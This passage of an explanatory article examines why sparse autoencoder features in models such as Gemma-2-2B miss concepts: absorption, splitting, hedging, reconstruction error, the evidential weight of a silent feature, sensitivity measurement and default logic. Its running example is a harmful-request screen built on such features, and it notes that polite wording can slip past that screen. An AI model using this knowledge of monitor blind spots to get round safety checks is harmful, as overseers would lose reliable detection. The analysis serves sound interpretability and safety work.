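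They then changed only one condition, so that one of the rarer concepts, the child, could occur only together with the parent, though still in 5% of inputs. The parent's feature became silent whenever the child was present. The direction of the child's feature became the sum of the two concepts' directions, so it supplied the parent's content as well. The autoencoder still learned the other two concepts perfectly.

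The sparsity penalty rewards this. Let p and c be the directions of the parent and the child, and let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The paper's proof considers these two features:

- the parent's feature has encoder weights p − δc and direction p
- the child's feature has encoder weights c and direction c + δp

If only the parent is present, the outputs are 1 and 0, whatever δ is. If both are present, the parent's feature outputs 1 − δ and the child's outputs 1, and the decoder adds up

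(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

The reconstruction is therefore perfect for every δ, but the total output on these inputs is 2 − δ. In the toy model the parent occurs alone in 20% of inputs and with the child in 5%, so the average total output is

0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × (2 − δ) = 0.30 − 0.05δ

Training can lower the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25 by raising δ to 1, and no measure of reconstruction will show that the feature is silent when it should be active. The proof allows the direction c + δp to be longer than 1. If its length is fixed at 1, as is usual, the child's output must grow to √(1 + δ²), but the total output on inputs with both concepts still falls from 2 to about 1.41. Top-k autoencoders have no such penalty, but absorption lets them use one of their k active features for something else. The researchers found the same pattern in a batch top-k autoencoder.

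Absorption can occur without a strict hierarchy. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's feature output 0.67 on inputs with both concepts and 1.00 on inputs with the parent alone. In another variant, where the parent's strength varied, the parent's feature output 0.22 at strength 1.0, 0.12 at 0.9 and nothing at 0.75 when the child was present. The researchers call this partial absorption. Such a feature can turn off completely if the parent is slightly weaker in the input or the threshold is slightly higher.

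### The "starts with S" feature

The researchers looked for the same effect in Gemma-2-2B, using Gemma Scope, a large public collection of autoencoders for that model. They tested first letters because anyone can tell whether a word starts with S. For each letter, they trained a probe on the model's activations and picked the feature whose encoder weights were closest in direction to the probe. No autoencoder's features classified first letters as well as the probes did.

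In one autoencoder with about 16,000 features at layer 3, feature 6510 looked like a "starts with S" detector and had an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most words starting with S but silent on "short", even though the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could name its first letter. Feature 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar forms, was active instead.

Feature 1085 points only slightly towards "starts with S". Its cosine similarity with the probe is 0.12, where 1 would mean identical directions and 0 unrelated ones. That is about a fifth of feature 6510's similarity. But feature 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as feature 6510 usually is on the words that activate it, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S".

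Two ablation tests, in which researchers remove something and measure the effect, showed that the model uses this contribution. The score was the correct letter's logit (raw output score) minus the average logit of the other 25 letters. In the first test, the researchers set features to zero one at a time and kept the reconstruction error in place. Removing feature 1085 lowered the score by more than 6, while removing any other feature changed it by less than 0.5.

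That result doesn't show which part of feature 1085 matters, because the feature's direction also carries whatever else the model represents about the word "short". For the second test, they removed the component along the "starts with S" probe from the feature's direction and repeated the ablation, and the large effect disappeared. The model therefore used the small "starts with S" component to identify the first letter of "short", even though anyone would label the feature "short".

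To count such cases, the researchers took words that the probe classified correctly but on which all the letter's own features were silent. They recorded absorption if one other feature had a much larger ablation effect than the rest (a lead of at least 1) and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and several they trained themselves on two other small models. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones.

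This measure probably undercounts, because it misses cases in which several features share the absorbed content or the main feature remains weakly active. It also doesn't work after layer 17, where ablating the word's own features no longer changes the answer, and it covers only first letters. Bussmann and colleagues found a similar gap in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, a feature for female words was active on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue", but in a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature was silent on "Lily", which had its own feature.

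Neither example involves harm, but the mechanism would work the same way for harmful requests. If a dictionary has a feature for requests about explosives, which are nearly always harmful, the general "harmful request" feature may be silent on those requests. An engineer who expects the feature to miss only subtle cases would then be wrong. A miss on a clear example is a warning sign, and the engineer can check it by finding which specific features are active on that example and repeating the two ablation tests on them.

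### Splitting, merging and hedging

Feature splitting replaces a general feature with several narrower ones that each cover some of its cases, whereas absorption leaves the general feature in place but inactive on some of them. For example, one Gemma Scope autoencoder at layer 0 has a feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". Each misses many words that start with the letter, but a person who knows about both can treat the concept as present when either is active.

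One way to test for splitting is to train a probe on the output of the single best feature, then on the outputs of the best two, and so on. *A is for Absorption* counts a split when an extra feature raises F1 by more than 0.03. The second feature raised F1 by about 0.08 for "L" but made almost no difference for "N".

The opposite can also happen, with several narrow concepts merging into a general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too, so results under that name don't always concern the same fault. They assume that each narrow concept, such as "apple" or "pear", is a shared "fruit" direction plus a part of its own with strength α. If k of them are present at once and each active feature costs λ, separate features cost λk and leave no error. A single "fruit" feature costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The single feature is cheaper when

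λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With two fruits present, that means a penalty above 2α². The dictionary then has no "apple" feature, and a label attached to the nearest substitute will be unreliable. When Zhang and colleagues trained top-k autoencoders on simulated data, the switch happened at or next to the predicted number of active features in 12 of 16 settings.

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a different kind of mixing, called hedging, which arises when a dictionary has too few features to give every concept its own. A feature then reconstructs the activations better if it blends in part of a correlated concept that has no feature.

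For example, suppose that concept 1 occurs alone in 30% of inputs and together with concept 2 in 10%, and that the autoencoder has a single feature, with the same weights in its encoder and decoder. If the feature's direction is exactly concept 1, the average squared error is 0.10, all of it from the missing concept 2. If the direction contains about 0.3 parts of concept 2 for each part of concept 1, the error falls to 0.07, the minimum. Chanin and colleagues found that adding a sparsity penalty did not change this optimal direction.

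If two concepts tend not to occur together, the feature for one blends in a little of the opposite of the other. When both do occur, that feature's output is lower than it should be and may fall below the threshold.

To detect hedging in real autoencoders, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new features to a trained dictionary and continued training. If the old features had partly represented the concepts that the new ones now represent, their directions should shift accordingly. They shifted by more than chance in every autoencoder tested, from 128 to 65,536 features. The shift was largest in small dictionaries, whereas absorption gets worse in large ones, so changing the dictionary's size reduces one problem but worsens the other.

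### Designs that reduce absorption

The best-known remedy is the Matryoshka autoencoder. In Bussmann and colleagues' version for Gemma-2-2B, the first 2,048 features have to reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. A "starts with S" feature among the first 2,048 still has to fire on "short", even if a later feature specialises in that word, because the smallest reconstruction doesn't include the later feature. Two features in the same group can still absorb each other.

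With an average of 40 active features per token, the Matryoshka autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary batch top-k autoencoder. It needed one feature per first letter, while the ordinary one needed three. However, it explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. Chanin and colleagues add that its inner dictionaries are more prone to hedging because they are small.

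*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes the penalty instead. The usual penalty adds up the outputs on each token separately. Suppose the parent occurs on four tokens and the child on one of them, all with strength 1. With a feature for each, the outputs total 5. With full absorption, the parent's feature is active on three tokens and the child's outputs √2 on the fourth, for a total of 4.41, so absorption gets the lower penalty. The new penalty takes the square root of the sum of each feature's squared outputs over the whole batch. The total is now √4 + 1 = 3 for separate features and √3 + √2 ≈ 3.15 for absorption. The method applies this penalty to pairs of features in proportion to how similar their directions are, so that it doesn't merge unrelated ones. Separate features get the lower penalty only when the strengths of the two concepts meet a certain condition, which 88% of the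 absorbed pairs examined in the paper did.

Jin and colleagues compared absorption rates for four designs, each with about 100 active features per token. OrtSAE is an earlier method that penalises features for having similar directions.

| Design | Gemma-2-2B (mean of five runs) | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch top-k | 19.1% | 14.7% | 0.74% |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 9.8% | 0.34% |
| C²R | 6.6% | 4.1% | 0.18% |
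| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 3.5% | 0.32% |

The paper claims that C²R has the lowest absorption on both of the larger models, but in its own figures Matryoshka's is lower on Llama-3-8B. C²R reconstructs the activations of Gemma-2-2B slightly better than Matryoshka. Its lead over OrtSAE there is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Even the plain design has an absorption rate below 1% on Qwen3-8B, so we can't infer much about one model's rate from another's.

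These rates come from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for autoencoders. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that two of SAEBench's measures of overall quality should not be used and that the others are noisier than researchers had assumed. Chanin did not audit the absorption measure because it diagnoses one specific fault rather than overall quality.

A low absorption rate doesn't guarantee high sensitivity, because absorption is only one cause of misses. On the artificial data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, Matryoshka autoencoders had the most accurate features of the designs tested, but their average F1 peaked at about 0.88, while probes trained on the same activations averaged 0.974. Every concept in that data has a fixed direction, which is the main assumption behind sparse autoencoders, so the shortfall comes from the autoencoders.

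### Content in the reconstruction error

An autoencoder's features also leave out part of each activation, called the reconstruction error. The autoencoders that Bussmann and colleagues compared left 28% to 30% of the variance unexplained, and a concept's direction may lie partly or wholly in this error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) showed that a linear function of the original activation predicts a large part of the error, so it isn't just random noise. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general-purpose Gemma Scope autoencoders with ones trained on clinical text. On clinical text, the errors of the general-purpose ones contained more linear structure that an autoencoder could in principle have represented. A general-purpose autoencoder is therefore more likely to lack a feature for a concept from a specialised field.

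A probe can help to find where the content went. Let q be the probe's direction and e the reconstruction error, x − x̂. By definition, the activation x is the sum of the constant b, the features' contributions and the error, so the probe's score (apart from its offset) splits in the same way:

q·x = q·b + f₁(q·d₁) + f₂(q·d₂) + … + fₙ(q·dₙ) + q·e

If the probe detects the concept while the labelled feature is silent, the other terms must account for the probe's score. One large term from a specific feature suggests absorption, moderate terms from several features suggest splitting, and a large q·e means that the dictionary doesn't capture the content. *A is for Absorption* proposes a version of this calculation for the feature terms, as a substitute for ablation that needs less compute and also works at late layers. Any mistakes in the probe carry over to the calculation, and it doesn't show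 whether the model uses the content.

### Suppression by another concept

A feature's encoder weights can point partly away from another concept's direction, so the feature's output falls when that concept is present. Absorption is a special case in which the parent feature's encoder weights, p − δc, subtract the child's direction, and the child's own feature supplies the parent's content instead. In other cases, the suppressed feature's content may not be replaced and ends up in the reconstruction error.

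To check for suppression, researchers can subtract the other concept's direction from the activation and run the encoder again. If the feature switches on, the other concept was suppressing it.

### Unknown and inapplicable values

A database cell can be empty for different reasons. Edgar Codd, who devised the relational model on which most databases rest, argued in the 1980s that a database should mark two kinds of missing value differently. One is a value that exists but isn't recorded, such as the phone number of an employee who hasn't supplied it. The other is a value that's missing because the property doesn't apply, such as the sales commission of an employee who doesn't sell anything. SQL, the standard query language, uses a single marker, NULL, for both, but keeps NULL distinct from zero and from "false".

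Codd's distinction also applies to features. The zero of feature 6510 on "short" is of the first kind, because the word has a first letter but the autoencoder has recorded it under another feature. Weak outputs, splitting and reconstruction error also produce zeros where the true value is "yes". A zero is of the second kind when the question has no answer at the place where someone reads the feature. A "past tense" feature is silent on a present-tense verb, but also on a noun, which has no tense, so someone who takes every zero to mean "present tense" will be wrong about the nouns. Similarly, the question of whether a request is harmful has no answer at a token before the request.

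A sparse autoencoder is less informative than SQL, which can mark a missing value as NULL. The autoencoder outputs the same zero when the answer is "no", when it failed to record the concept and when the question doesn't apply. An engineer can partly separate these cases by storing a probe's result next to each zero. If the probe correctly detects the concept, the zero is what Codd called a missing but applicable value. If the probe is negative, all three cases remain possible, because the probe may have missed the concept too.

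## How much a silent feature should change one's belief

An engineer who sees a zero activation rarely knows whether the concept is absent or the feature missed it. But the engineer can use ordinary probability to work out how likely a miss is, as doctors do when they interpret a negative test for a disease.

### The likelihood ratio of silence

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 prompts contain a harmful request, and that the "harmful request" feature fires on 50% of those prompts (its sensitivity) and on 1% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). The feature is then silent on 941 prompts, 50 harmful and 891 harmless, so its silence lowers the probability of a harmful request from 10% to 5.3% (50/941).

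Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 10% becomes 1 to 9:

odds of X after silence = odds of X before × (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio of silence, which is the probability of silence when X is present divided by the probability of silence when X is absent. Here it is 0.5/0.99, or about 0.51, so silence roughly halves the odds. With the same prior probability of 10% and false-alarm rate of 1%, other sensitivities give these results:

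| Sensitivity | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability of X if silent | Probability of X if active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 91.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 1.1% | 90.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 5.3% | 84.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 8.2% | 69.0% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10% | 10% |

The first engineer's closed-world reading is correct only in the top row, where the sensitivity is 1 and silence rules out X however common X is. The second engineer is right that silence proves nothing at any lower sensitivity, and Reiter's definitions were about proof. But silence should still change the engineer's belief in every row except the bottom one, where the sensitivity equals the false-alarm rate and the feature doesn't detect X.

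When a feature with a sensitivity of 0.2 is active, it usefully raises the probability that the concept is present from 10% to 69%, but its silence barely lowers that probability. The false-alarm rate has little effect on the evidence from silence as long as it is low. At a sensitivity of 0.5, raising it from 0% to 5% changes the likelihood ratio of silence only from 0.50 to 0.53. For anyone who plans to act on silence, most of the effort is therefore best spent measuring sensitivity.

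A negative result from a good probe is much stronger evidence. On the artificial data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, where the true concepts are known, probes had an average sensitivity of 0.968 and almost no false alarms. A negative result from such a probe divides the odds that the concept is present by about 31, which would lower a probability of 10% to about 0.4%.

The sensitivity the company needs depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose it wants at most 1% of the prompts it lets through to be harmful. If 10% of all prompts are harmful, the feature needs a sensitivity of 0.91. If 2% are, 0.51 is enough, although the feature then misses nearly half of the harmful requests. So when a feature is silent, a low probability that the concept is present can be due more to the concept's rarity than to the feature's quality.

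### Absence of evidence

If a feature's sensitivity is above its false-alarm rate, its silence is evidence that X is absent. Such a feature is more likely to be active when X is present, so it is more likely to be silent when X is absent. The law of likelihood says that an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first. Philosophers have used this law to test the slogan "absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence", which is false for such features if taken literally.

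The slogan is more plausible as a claim about how strong the evidence is. For example, a fossil intermediate between two species is evidence that they share an ancestor. Suppose that intermediates certainly existed if there was a common ancestor and had a 10% chance of existing otherwise. Suppose also that researchers have a 1% chance of finding a fossil if intermediates existed. Finding one multiplies the odds of a common ancestor by 10, while failing to find one multiplies them by 0.991. The failure is evidence against common ancestry, but it is so weak that a biologist can ignore it. A feature with very low sensitivity gives similarly weak evidence of absence when it is silent.

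Another defence of the slogan is that absence of evidence is usually not *objective* evidence, because nobody has an objective basis for the probabilities involved. For example, an engineer who has never measured a feature's sensitivity can only guess how much evidence its silence provides, though it probably provides some.

Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that the probabilistic view doesn't fit practice in geology and palaeontology, where researchers treat missing evidence as informative even when they had little expectation of finding any. Brewer thinks they do this because it gives them a framework for investigating auxiliary hypotheses, such as whether the evidence would have survived. The likelihood ratio allows such absences to count as weak evidence, so the objection mainly affects the stricter view that absence counts only when one strongly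 expects to find something. Brewer's point is still useful for features, since an unexpected silence is a reason to check the layer, the threshold and the more specific features.

The engineer should also use everything the autoencoder outputs. Suppose the general "harmful request" feature is silent but a feature for requests about explosives is active. If the specific feature has absorbed the general one, this combination is common among harmful prompts and rare among harmless ones, so it raises the probability of harm even though the general feature's silence alone would lower it.

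How people collect observations also affects what those observations are evidence for. Suppose that someone catches 50 fish in a lake with a net that only holds fish longer than 10 inches. Every fish in the catch will be longer than 10 inches whether all the fish in the lake are that long or only half of them are, so the catch doesn't favor either hypothesis. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. For the same reason, texts that someone gathered because they activate a feature can't reveal its misses.

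### Why repeated silence misleads

An engineer might try to strengthen weak evidence by repeating the test, for example by rewording a prompt ten times and checking the feature on each version. If the feature has a sensitivity of 0.5 and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses a harmful request all ten times is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Silence on all ten versions would then lower the probability of harm from 10% to about 0.01%.

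But if the feature always detects half of all harmful requests and never detects the other half, its sensitivity is still 0.5, and the chance of ten silences on a harmful request is also 0.5. Ten silent readings then give hardly more evidence than one. Absorption can cause systematic misses like this, since a feature that is silent on "short" because another feature fires on that word instead will be silent the next time too.

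Even a small blind spot limits how much repeated silence can show. Suppose the feature never detects 1% of harmful requests and has an independent 50% chance of detecting each of the others on every reading. Its sensitivity on a single reading is 0.495, which no ordinary test could distinguish from 0.5. But the chance that ten readings of a harmful request are all silent is about 0.011, eleven times as high as it would be without the blind spot. However many readings the engineer adds, the chance that all of them are silent can't fall below 0.01.

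*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that further agreement can even weaken a conclusion. In its main example, a laboratory tests whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy, which are equally likely beforehand. The test looks for a trace element that indicates British origin, and it is wrong 30% of the time. But 1% of pots come from workshops that added the element themselves, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. The probability that the pot is British peaks at about 95% after five positive results. After 20 it falls to about 62%, because an ordinary British pot would probably have produced some negative results by then, and contamination is now a likely explanation.

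The same reversal can happen with silence. If false alarms are independent and occur on 1% of readings, a harmless prompt should eventually activate the feature by accident, but a request in the blind spot never will. With the 1% blind spot above, the probability of harm falls to a minimum of 0.13% after 13 silences, then rises to 0.30% after 100.

Misses in real autoencoders are far from independent. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* tested top-k autoencoders on GPT-2 by rewording texts on which a feature was active and checking whether it stayed active. The paper sorted the activations by margin, the amount by which the feature's score on the original text exceeded the cut-off for the top k. Rewording removed 94.1% of the activations closest to the cut-off, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it. An average sensitivity therefore combines activations that nearly always survive rewording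 with others that almost never do, and repeating the test on the second kind mostly produces another miss.

### Measuring the sensitivity of thousands of features

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* is the most direct attempt to measure how often features fail to activate on relevant text. For each feature, the researchers searched 2 million tokens of text for passages that activated it. They chose 15 short excerpts: the ten with the strongest activations and five picked at random, with stronger activations more likely to be picked. They asked GPT-4.1-mini to write new texts that shared whatever the excerpts had in common and varied in the same ways. A feature's sensitivity was the share of ten such texts that activated it.

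The language model had no label to work from. In early trials, adding automatic descriptions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the descriptions were often too general. Leaving them out makes it possible to distinguish a poor label from a feature that fails on inputs like its own examples. It also means the result differs somewhat from the figure the engineer needs, the share of all harmful requests that activate the feature.

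The main experiment used an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on the middle of Gemma-2-2B. From a random sample of 10,000 features, the researchers kept the 2,061 that had at least 15 activating excerpts and were still active on at least 90% of the excerpts after shortening. Most of these had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 whose automatic descriptions scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. A good description score therefore does not guarantee high sensitivity, and the correlation between the two was only 0.24.

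Ten texts per feature is a small test, but chance doesn't explain the 82. If all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 0.9, only about two would be active on five or fewer of their ten texts. Eight of the well-described features scored zero, but three of those scores may be too low because the generated texts began with the words meant to activate the feature, which left the model almost no context.

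To check that the generated texts were fair tests, people compared new passages with a feature's real examples without knowing where the passages came from. They rated 79% of 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, and only one as unrelated. They rated 83% of 24 passages that had activated it as indistinguishable. This is good evidence that most of the failures were real misses by a human standard, though a feature may track a narrower property that readers don't notice.

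The filter makes the results look better than they would for a whole dictionary. It removed features that are rarely active or depend on longer context, and a feature for an uncommon kind of harmful request could easily be both. In a separate set of 112 smaller autoencoders, features averaged a sensitivity of 0.83 before the second condition was applied and 0.98 after.

Wider autoencoders had lower sensitivity. Across 29 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, average sensitivity ranged from 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 features and from 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. That roughly doubles the share of misses and therefore the likelihood ratio of silence. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for how often features were active. It also appeared in the smaller autoencoders, which covered seven designs, including Matryoshka. At a given width, autoencoders with more active features per token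 had higher sensitivity.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* reports nearly the opposite for features active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs. Quadrupling the width hardly changed their sensitivity, while raising k from 32 to 128 lowered it from 0.65 to 0.50. The difference may come from the tests. The rewording test includes texts on which a feature barely made the top k, and a higher k probably adds more of these, whereas the other study started mainly from each feature's strongest examples. The rewording test also averaged activations over all the tokens in a text, although the autoencoders had learned to reconstruct single tokens. Neither trend is a sound basis for estimating the sensitivity of one particular feature.

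Features can look much less reliable when researchers instead start from the label and check whether the feature responds to matching text. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of ordinary text for their relevance to concepts from *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They kept snippets rated at least 9 out of 10 and counted a feature as active if it responded to any token. The "brain sciences", "transit infrastructure" and "popular tourist attractions" features were silent on most of the snippets about their own concepts. For example, the "brain sciences" feature missed a passage about the growth of nerve fibres, and the "popular tourist attractions" feature missed one about Angkor Wat. Other features in the same dictionaries covered more of the snippets, including one for the history of tourist attractions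 that was active on all the snippets rated 9 or 10 for that concept.

These features had looked convincing because their strong activations nearly always fitted their labels. Their results differ from the averages around 0.9 largely because one method uses more texts like a feature's own examples, while the other tests for the whole concept in ordinary text. The engineer's question about harmful requests also concerns the whole concept in ordinary text.

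### How many tests a claim needs

A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence of high sensitivity. If a feature's true sensitivity is s, the chance that it is active on all of n independent test inputs is sⁿ. When s is 0.74, the chance of ten hits in ten tests is about 5%, so after such a result the 95% lower confidence bound on s is only about 0.74. If the true value is that low, a silent feature lowers a 10% probability of harm to 2.8%.

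To find how many hits in a row a stronger claim needs, solve sⁿ ≤ 0.05 for n. The number rises quickly, and a single miss increases it by more than half:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Tests needed with no misses | Tests needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of at least 0.90 | 29 | 46 |
| Sensitivity of at least 0.95 | 59 | 93 |
| Sensitivity of at least 0.99 | 299 | 473 |

If n samples contain no misses, a quick approximate upper bound on the miss rate is 3/n. No finite number of hits gives a lower bound of 1 on the hit rate, so sampling alone can't establish the closed-world reading for an open-ended range of inputs.

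The Bayesian version starts from a prior belief about the feature's sensitivity. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, ten hits in ten tests give a probability of 11/12, or 0.92, that the feature will detect the next case. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) shows that after one failure in n trials, the probability of success on the next trial is n/(n + 2), which is 0.83 for nine hits and one miss. A single miss reduces the probability that the feature detects every case to zero, but it only lowers the estimate of the feature's sensitivity.

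All these figures assume independent tests. Ten rewordings of one request can behave almost like a single test. Texts that a language model writes in one batch may also resemble each other. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, 28% of pairs of generated texts shared a run of at least two tokens, compared with 18% of pairs of real examples. Averages over thousands of features are also much more precise than the score of any one feature, so a feature meant for use as a screen needs its own larger test.

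Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity hard to quantify because it is difficult to generate text about a concept without bias. As a basic check, they ran their "Golden Gate Bridge" feature on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, and it was strongly active each time. The feature therefore isn't limited to English, but a few translations of a very typical sentence can't support a high lower bound on its sensitivity.

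### Sensitivity depends on the inputs

A sceptic could object that a feature has no single sensitivity, because the share of harmful requests that activate it depends on which harmful requests we count, and the label doesn't specify them. The likelihood ratio would then have no definite value either.

Medicine has long faced this problem. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* points out that the usual definition of sensitivity, the proportion of people with a disease who test positive, leaves out the population those people belong to. Contrary to what early work assumed, the population matters, partly because most tests apply a cut-off to something continuous, and partly because a disease can be more severe in one population than in another. Both reasons also apply to features, which have thresholds and may respond more strongly to blunt requests than to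 subtle ones.

Doctors call the resulting variation the spectrum effect. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* documents it for the detection of a stomach bacterium in tissue samples. According to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016), a test developed where a disease is common will typically be less sensitive where the disease is rarer. A feature tested on obviously harmful prompts could likewise be less sensitive when used on ordinary traffic.

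A feature's sensitivity on a population is the average of its sensitivities on each kind of input, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose a feature detects 95% of blunt harmful requests but only 40% of polite ones. On a test set in which 90% of the harmful requests are blunt, its sensitivity is 0.895. If only 30% of the harmful requests in the company's traffic are blunt, its sensitivity there is 0.565. With the same prior and false-alarm rate as before, the test-set sensitivity gives a 1.2% probability that a request is harmful when the feature is silent, but the correct probability for the company's traffic is 4.7%.

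The results in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* also varied with the choice of texts. The same trained autoencoders had a sensitivity of 0.585 for rare features on a collection of 148 text pairs and 0.467 on another of 1,712. Some of the gap may be sampling error, since the first collection is small and the reported error bars cover only differences between training runs.

The objection is therefore a good reason to reject a single number that isn't tied to a population, but not to reject the calculation. The prior probability also depends on the population, and nobody considers it meaningless for that reason. An engineer can draw test prompts from the company's own traffic, or measure each kind of request separately and weight the results. Either way, people still have to find the harmful prompts in the sample without relying on the feature, and the annotation gaps discussed earlier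 will affect the estimate.

Separate figures are also better for judging a single prompt. If the prompt is politely worded, the relevant sensitivity is 0.40, and the average over all traffic makes the feature's silence look like stronger evidence than it is. The mix of prompts can also change after the test. If users learn that polite wording gets harmful requests past the screen, more of them will use it, and the feature's average sensitivity will fall towards 0.40 even though the model and the autoencoder have not changed.

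## Reading a label as a default rule with exceptions

The third engineer assumes that a prompt is harmless when the "harmful request" feature is inactive, but drops the assumption if other evidence suggests harm. Doing this with probabilities alone would require a probability for every combination of evidence, which few engineers have. Logicians worked out rules for such assumptions in the late 1970s, under the name of default reasoning. Applying their results to features is again an inference beyond their work.

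### Reiter's default rule

A default rule lets someone draw a conclusion as long as nothing else they believe contradicts it. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treats such conclusions as beliefs that later observations may change or overturn. Each rule has three parts, shown here for "birds typically fly":

- *Prerequisite:* x is a bird.
- *Consistency condition:* "x flies" does not contradict anything else we believe.
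- *Conclusion:* x flies.

If all we know about Tweety is that she is a bird, we can conclude that she flies. We can no longer conclude this once we learn that she is a penguin and that penguins don't fly. Reiter, in *On Reasoning by Default*, explains why an ordinary rule with a list of exceptions can't replace a default rule here. To apply "all birds fly except penguins, ostriches and fledglings", we would first have to prove that Tweety is none of these, and we know too little about her to do that. A default rule requires only that nothing we know makes her an exception.

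The third engineer's rule has the same form. If M means "it is consistent to assume", it reads:

silent(p) : M harmless(p) / harmless(p)

The prerequisite is that the feature is inactive on prompt p, and the conclusion is that p is harmless. Reiter also counts the closed-world assumption as a default. The first and third engineers therefore differ mainly in how much they check. The first relies only on one feature being inactive, while the third also checks other features, a probe and the text of the prompt.

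Default logic allows either "harmless" or "harmful" as the presumption. Another of Reiter's examples is a rule for reasoning about change, under which we assume that painting a box leaves a cube where it was unless we can deduce otherwise. That rule infers a positive fact from the failure to prove its negation. A company could likewise treat prompts as harmful until shown to be harmless. The choice depends on how bad each kind of error would be, which a default rule doesn't include.

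Not every statement with "most" supports a default. Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, contrast "most birds fly", which describes a typical bird, with "most voters prefer Carter", which only gives a proportion of voters. We wouldn't assume that Maureen prefers Carter just because she is a voter. It is hard to say which kind of statement this is: "most prompts that don't activate the feature are harmless". It can be true of a useless feature simply because harmful requests are rare. Some researchers in the 1980s held that default reasoning is really reasoning about likelihood. That view suits features better, since nobody has an independent idea of what a typical prompt that doesn't activate the feature looks like.

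### Withdrawing a conclusion about "short"

The "starts with S" feature in Gemma-2-2B, feature 6510, is inactive on "short", where feature 1085 is active instead. Its label could be read as the rule that the feature is active on every word that starts with S except "short". A reader who sees only the feature's output has to reason from the feature to the word: if the feature is inactive, the word does not start with S, unless it is "short".

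*Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a section of an online textbook on artificial intelligence, gives a standard way to write such rules. The rule includes the condition that the case is not abnormal (ab), and other rules define what counts as abnormal. The sign ~ means "it cannot be derived that":

not-S ← feature 6510 silent ∧ ~ab

ab ← feature 1085 active

The reader's conclusion then changes as facts come in:

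| What the reader knows | What follows about the word |
|---|---|
| Feature 6510 is silent | It does not start with S |
| Feature 1085 is also active | Nothing |
| Feature 1085 is active only on forms of "short" | It starts with S |

In ordinary logic, extra facts never remove a conclusion. Here the second fact removes a conclusion and the third leads to its opposite, so logicians call this reasoning non-monotonic. Exceptions can have exceptions. In the textbook's example, a resort on a beach normally offers swimming, but not if it lies in an enclosed bay near a big city. That exception doesn't apply if the resort is in British Columbia. For the company, an active explosives feature could cancel the presumption that a prompt is harmless, and a question about storing fireworks safely could restore it.

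Withdrawing one conclusion can mean withdrawing others that depend on it. Reiter imagines a travel consultant who plans a whole trip on the assumption that the customer starts from Palo Alto. If the customer turns out to start from Los Angeles, the consultant has to redo the first leg and perhaps the last, but not the rest. Reiter's solution is to store each conclusion with the default assumptions behind it. The company could do the same by recording which prompts it let through only because a feature did not activate. If it later finds that the feature misses requests about explosives, it can recheck those prompts and any statistics or training data that relied on them, though it can't take back answers the chatbot has already given.

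The consistency condition has a serious weakness, because an exception can't block a conclusion if nobody checks for it. A reader who doesn't check feature 1085 will conclude that "short" does not start with S, and the default rule permits this. The reliability of a default reading therefore depends on how well the reader searches for exceptions. An exception such as "unless the request is subtly harmful" is useless without some way to recognize subtle harm.

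### From "if" to "if and only if"

Programming languages such as Prolog build in a related rule. Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, describes a system that infers "not P" when every possible proof of P fails, and shows what one has to assume for this to be valid. Suppose the company has two rules:

harmful ← general feature active

harmful ← explosives feature active

They say when a prompt is harmful, but not that these are the only ways for it to be harmful. Clark's completion adds that claim by joining the rules and turning "if" into "if and only if":

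harmful ↔ general feature active ∨ explosives feature active

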